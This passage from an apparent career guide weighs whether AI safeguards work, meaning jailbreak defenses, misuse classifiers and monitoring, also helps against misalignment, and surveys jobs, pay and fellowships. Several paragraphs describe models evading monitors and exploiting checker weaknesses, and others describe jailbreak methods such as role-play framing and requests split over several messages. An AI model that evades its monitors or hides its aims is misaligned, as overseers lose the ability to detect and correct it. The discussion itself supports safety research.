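Some safeguards research applies to open-weight models. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that a jailbreak has less to bring out, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. Researchers are also trying to make safety training harder to undo. In 2023, Greenblatt considered removing biology data quite feasible. Gleave says the obstacle now is that companies don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI can test such methods on a small model for about $100,000 a run, and it has a $2 million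 grant program for open-weight safety. The commenter's objection is therefore a strong one against spending another year on one company's API classifiers, but it doesn't apply to this research.

### Does the work help with misalignment?

Another commenter under Orr's post, the one who saw transfer to misalignment as the main reason for safeguards work, thought the work's political effects might carry over in addition to its methods. The commenter thought it reasonable to expect safeguards work to help with misalignment as much as fairly thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if the person doing it deliberately aimed for that. But the commenter still advised people worried about misalignment to prefer the alignment team unless they had a strong comparative advantage in safeguards or a particularly exciting project there.

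The technical reason to expect jailbreak research to help with misalignment is that many alignment plans use one model to train or check another. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI calls the checking model a "helper" and warns that the main model may learn to exploit its weaknesses. It judges this risk to be high for many popular alignment plans and present in all of them. If a certain phrasing makes a monitor overlook a harmful action, the monitor will fail whether a person chose that phrasing or the model did.

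The Hugging Face incident shows where such skills could help. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and Gleave attributed this mainly to a lack of internal monitoring. People who have run monitors that use little compute over millions of conversations know much of what internal monitoring requires. But safeguards also hindered the investigation, as OpenAI had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help analyze the attack.

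Other parts of the work transfer poorly. Identity checks and account bans are useful against customers, but a company can't ban its own model in the same way. Filters on requests don't help when the request is innocent. Monitoring may also be less reliable against a misaligned model. Gleave's first choice for a single defense is to make the model reason in writing and monitor the transcript, because jailbroken models tend to write down the harmful thing they are about to do. A model hiding its aims might not write them down, and in Anthropic's test Claude Opus 5.5 often got past a monitor that couldn't see its reasoning.

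In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Greenblatt expected the solutions to API misuse and catastrophic misalignment to be mostly separate, but thought his approach of monitoring and human review would transfer well to misalignment. This fits later evidence, which makes transfer plausible for monitoring but much less so for the rest of a safeguards team's work.

The political benefit is more doubtful. In the 2023 exchange, one participant argued that misuse research matters mostly because governments will regulate only after someone demonstrates that models are dangerous. Another replied that tests of dangerous capabilities provide that demonstration, while countermeasures don't particularly help.

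### A worked comparison

O'Gara wanted robustness to count as safety research in a field that he expected to grow to 10,000 people. He suggested that it should take up no more than 5 or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety, and never claimed that it was the best choice for a particular person. Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this. A field can need some safeguards researchers even if the next person to join would do more good elsewhere.

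A rough calculation shows which disagreements matter most for that next person. Suppose they can choose between a safeguards job and a misalignment job. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Safeguards job | Misalignment job |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total AI risk | 20% | 60% |
| Part of that risk the work can reach | 30% | 50% |
| Reduction in the reachable part, thanks to this person | 0.1% | 0.02% |
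| Spread: share of the reachable risk at companies that use the results | 25% | 50% |
| Reduction in total risk (the four multiplied) | 15 in a million | 30 in a million |

The third row is the counterfactual reduction in risk, meaning the reduction beyond what the next candidate would have achieved. If the researcher would cut the reachable misuse risk by 0.5% and the next candidate would have cut it by 0.4%, the counterfactual reduction is 0.1%.

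In this example, the misalignment job does twice as much good, even though the researcher makes five times as much progress in safeguards. If progress were 0.02% in both jobs, the misalignment job would do ten times as much good. Progress is also the hardest row to estimate, particularly for misalignment, where feedback is slow.

Since the factors multiply, the safeguards job reduces risk more than the misalignment job if any one of its numbers more than doubles. Reach would have to rise above 60%, which is hard to believe while anyone can download a model and break its safeguards in hours. Spread would have to rise above 50%, which would require companies to start adopting published defenses they have so far left unused. The researcher's own contribution could more easily double, if the other candidates were weak.

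Even without any of these changes, the ranking can reverse if safeguards work also helps with misalignment. Let *t* be how much the safeguards job reduces misalignment risk, as a fraction of how much the same person would reduce it in the misalignment job. The safeguards job's total is then 15 + 30*t* in a million, which equals the misalignment job's 30 when *t* is 50% and reaches 45 when *t* is 100%. Reducing false positives on students' biology questions would probably leave *t* far below 50%, but building monitors that also watch the company's own agents could plausibly raise it above 50%.

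## What are the jobs, and how do people get them?

Employers hire people to research new defenses, engineer the classifiers already in use, attack systems to find weaknesses, and judge whether activity in a dangerous subject is harmful. The job a person takes mostly determines whether they, for example, build monitors that could also watch a company's own agents or spend the year reducing false positives.

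### Research on new defenses

In early 2025, Anthropic advertised jobs on Sharma's Safeguards Research Team. Example projects included training language models to get around Anthropic's own safety techniques, building tools to test machine-generated jailbreaks, and running experiments on methods such as debate between AI models. New hires would also contribute to papers, blog posts and talks. Applicants needed significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with AI safety research.

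Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* role, listed online by April 2026, is on a newer team that works closer to the product. Its members search usage data for patterns of abuse, try to identify malicious accounts and organizations, and build prototype defenses. They test the prototypes with offline analysis and on part of the traffic. The researcher then decides whether to drop a prototype or hand it to the team that runs the production systems.

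Suppose a researcher suspects that one group is splitting a weapons project across ten accounts, each asking for one step. A prototype that links the accounts finds the group in old data, but it also flags thirty students working on the same chemistry assignment. If the researcher can't find a signal that distinguishes the group from the students, they should probably drop the prototype, even if the method is clever.

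Anthropic is building its Safeguards Labs team with about three researchers for every software engineer. The engineers turn promising prototypes into reliable production systems, according to the job listing *Software Engineer, Safeguards Labs*.

For Labs, Anthropic doesn't require familiarity with AI safety research, and applicants' main background needn't be in language models. It wants people who have worked independently from vague problems to concrete results. It expects them to write up findings for colleagues, but the advertisement doesn't mention papers, so anyone who wants to publish should ask before accepting. The contrast is between two different teams, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped publishing. Anthropic presented its second-generation classifiers in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

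OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* is a more senior job that includes setting research directions and putting new methods into the training of the company's main models. OpenAI asks for at least four years of experience in AI safety, which rules out most people from other fields.

### Engineering, attack and subject expertise

Engineers who build deployed classifiers need experience in machine learning more than in safety. In *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), Anthropic asks for at least four years of engineering or applied research, in a company or a university. The work includes generating synthetic training data and detecting harms that span many exchanges, such as a coordinated cyberattack. Engineers also defend agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read.

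People hired for offensive work usually have a background in security. For its *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* role, Anthropic asks for at least three years of penetration testing, vulnerability research or similar work, and favors applicants who have reported software flaws or spoken at hacker conferences. The engineer studies how criminals might use language models to exploit flaws at scale, writes programs that automate known attacks, and helps open-source developers fix the flaws found. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) is a similar opening. In its career guide *AI security*, 80,000 Hours argues that a security professional can learn the necessary AI faster than an AI specialist can learn security. This seems right for offensive work, but less so for training classifiers.

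Subject experts review individual cases and write safety rules. In July 2026, Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse. According to Anthropic's advertisement, its chemical and explosives analyst will read real conversations and quickly decide whether each is harmless research or a credible attempt at harm. The biology analyst also designs automated enforcement systems, and Anthropic wants someone with a biology background and experience policing abuse on online platforms. The policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives turns technical knowledge into safety rules, and Anthropic asks for five to eight or more years of experience in chemical weapons or explosives defense.

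Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) and OpenAI's *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk* (2026) show what companies pay for such knowledge. The table compares these jobs with the more technical ones. OpenAI's figures are for base pay, and it also offers equity.

| Work | Employer | Advertised | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Research Team | Anthropic | Early 2025 | $320,000–$560,000 |
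| Safeguards Labs research | Anthropic | By April 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Robustness research | OpenAI | Undated | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Classifier engineering | Anthropic | October 2025, updated August 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Offensive security | Anthropic | By May 2026 | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Security of AI agents | OpenAI | May 2026 | $293,000–$405,000 |
| Nuclear and radiological analysis | Anthropic | July 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 |
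| Cyber policy | OpenAI | May 2026 | $207,000–$295,000 |

Subject experts are paid the most when they also do research. According to Axios, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher specializing in biological and chemical risks.

### Ways in

People from outside AI safety can take the direct route. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Orr asked for a strong machine learning background, applied or academic, and said no specific safety experience was necessary. He was hiring at several levels, including manager. But most of these jobs require years of experience in some field, so a recent graduate will usually need another route.

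The Anthropic Fellows Program gives people four months of paid research with a mentor from the company. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, publications or earlier machine learning experience, though it required fluent Python for the 2026 safety cohorts. The deadline for the January 2027 cohort was October 18, but Anthropic takes applications on a rolling basis.

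Safety fellows in mid-2026 received a stipend of $3,850 a week. For economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, Anthropic offers $4,615 a week, or about $80,000 over the four months. It doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. That is a high rate for such a short program, but it applies only to people who got in. In an earlier advertisement, Anthropic said 25 to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received full-time offers.

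Fellows' work can also be used in deployed products. One fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks using only a handful of examples, and Anthropic calls the method a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards.

MATS offers a wider choice of mentors, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere. It lists safeguards as one of Ethan Perez's mentoring areas. Applications for the winter program closed in September. The next program runs from June 1 to August 20, 2027, and applications open on December 17, 2026. MATS pays $19,200, provides $24,000 for computing, and covers housing, food, travel and, where necessary, a J1 visa. The visa makes MATS a better option for someone who can't meet the Fellows Program's work requirements.

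For the winter round, the first stage took a few hours and included a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical research applicants who advanced could then face a three-to-five-hour coding assessment and a test of research taste, followed by interviews with mentors. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS says more than 80% of those who apply get it. It reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, though many of them would probably have done so without the program.

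### Employers outside Anthropic

OpenAI may suit someone who wants to work on both misuse and misalignment. Its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* job is on the Preparedness team, which is responsible for keeping safeguards against both on track. The robustness job lets a researcher directly influence how OpenAI trains its models, though the advertisement doesn't mention publishing.

Nicholas Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years because approval for security and privacy papers had become considerably harder to get. He blamed the leadership and praised his colleagues. This is one researcher's account from March 2025, and he kept the details of his complaints private, so applicants should ask current staff what they can publish. Still, Gemini was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply, so a researcher who could get Google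 to adopt better defenses might achieve more there than at a company that already has them.

A job at the UK AI Security Institute offers influence over several developers at once. The institute advertised direct lines to the prime minister's office in its *Misuse Red Team* listing, which closed to applicants on September 30, 2026. The team builds automated attacks on safeguards, and the institute says its members may work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan. It hires at every level from junior to principal scientist. The institute also publishes research, including an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The pay is much lower, at 65,000 to 145,000 a year (presumably in pounds) for red team work in London, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest*.

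FAR.AI has less access to government but more freedom to compare companies in public, as it did with its leaderboard. People would be unlikely to trust such a ranking if a developer's own employee published it. But FAR.AI can only report a jailbreak; it can't make the developer fix it. 80,000 Hours says nonprofits and small companies in AI security can pay as much as other security employers, though frontier AI companies pay a lot more than most.

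### What to put in a portfolio

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Javier Rando advises most researchers against publishing new jailbreaks, though doing so looks like an obvious way to get noticed. He compares the field to researchers' competition for higher scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. He argues that too many papers take a known weakness and exploit it slightly better. One sign that these papers add little is that researchers still test defenses with the original GCG attack, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, instead of its many improved versions.

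*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) offers an alternative model from older security research on buffer overflows, in which an attacker puts more data into a program's memory than it has room for. After the classic article on the attack, the important work went into fundamentally new ways of exploiting the flaw or defenses against it. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Rando says a worthwhile jailbreak paper should break a system that its developers claim is robust, or examine a new kind of product, such as an agent. It should not offer another fictional scenario, another encoding or a small change that gets around the latest patch.

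Suppose a student finds that setting harmful requests in a courtroom drama raises an attack's success rate on an old model from 70% to 75%. By Rando's standard, the field learns nothing from this, because everyone knows that role-play works. The student would contribute more by finding that a published filter, which its inventors call robust, checks each message separately and so misses a request split over four messages. That would explain why the defense fails. A fix tested against attackers who know about it would be better still, especially if the student also reported how many harmless requests it blocks and how much computing it needs, which companies must know to decide whether they can use it.

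Colleagues objected that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge. Rando largely agreed, but thought people should choose more promising problems when they can. So repeating a known attack is acceptable as a first exercise, but it shouldn't be the main item in an application. Rando also responded to the objection that systems are becoming harder to break, saying that most of the progress comes from closed products with many components, which outsiders find hard to study. That is an argument for giving outsiders better access, but it is also one reason some researchers take jobs inside companies.

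### The risks of working inside a company

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on February 9, 2026, after two years. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) published his letter to colleagues in full. Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there, including developing defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, putting them into production, and writing one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He also praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions.

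In the same letter he said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, the organization and society. He wrote that at Anthropic "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't name a decision or say that the pressure had affected the safeguards. The letter supports the claim that this research reaches production, but it is also a warning from the person who led the team.

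People who joined have been more positive, though they had seen less. Orr praised the company's sense of mission and internal openness, but he had been there only a few weeks and said he might be in a honeymoon period. Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff before joining, and concluded that they shared his belief in publishing safety research. He still committed to only one year, because he thought the future was changing too fast to plan further ahead. He also advised never trusting a company completely, and admitted he had received assurances that others might not get.

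In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith described the terms he negotiated before joining to work on Claude's character. He needs approval for public writing about his work at Anthropic, but can write about other AI topics in his own name. He worried that a high salary and company shares would bias him, so he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit or see the shares lose value. He joined despite a real concern that Anthropic was absorbing so much of the AI safety community's talent. Carlini and Carlsmith were both well known when they negotiated. A new graduate will have less bargaining power, but can still ask for publication terms in writing and avoid a lifestyle that depends on the salary.

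Anthropic staff have also criticized the company while still working there. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, reports that three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed his account. One of them, Alignment Science lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This is good evidence that senior safety staff can speak bluntly in public, though a junior employee might reasonably feel less secure.

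People can leave one company and still work in the field. Orr and Carlini both came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, and Hawley reports that Dylan Scandinaro, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness the same month Sharma resigned.
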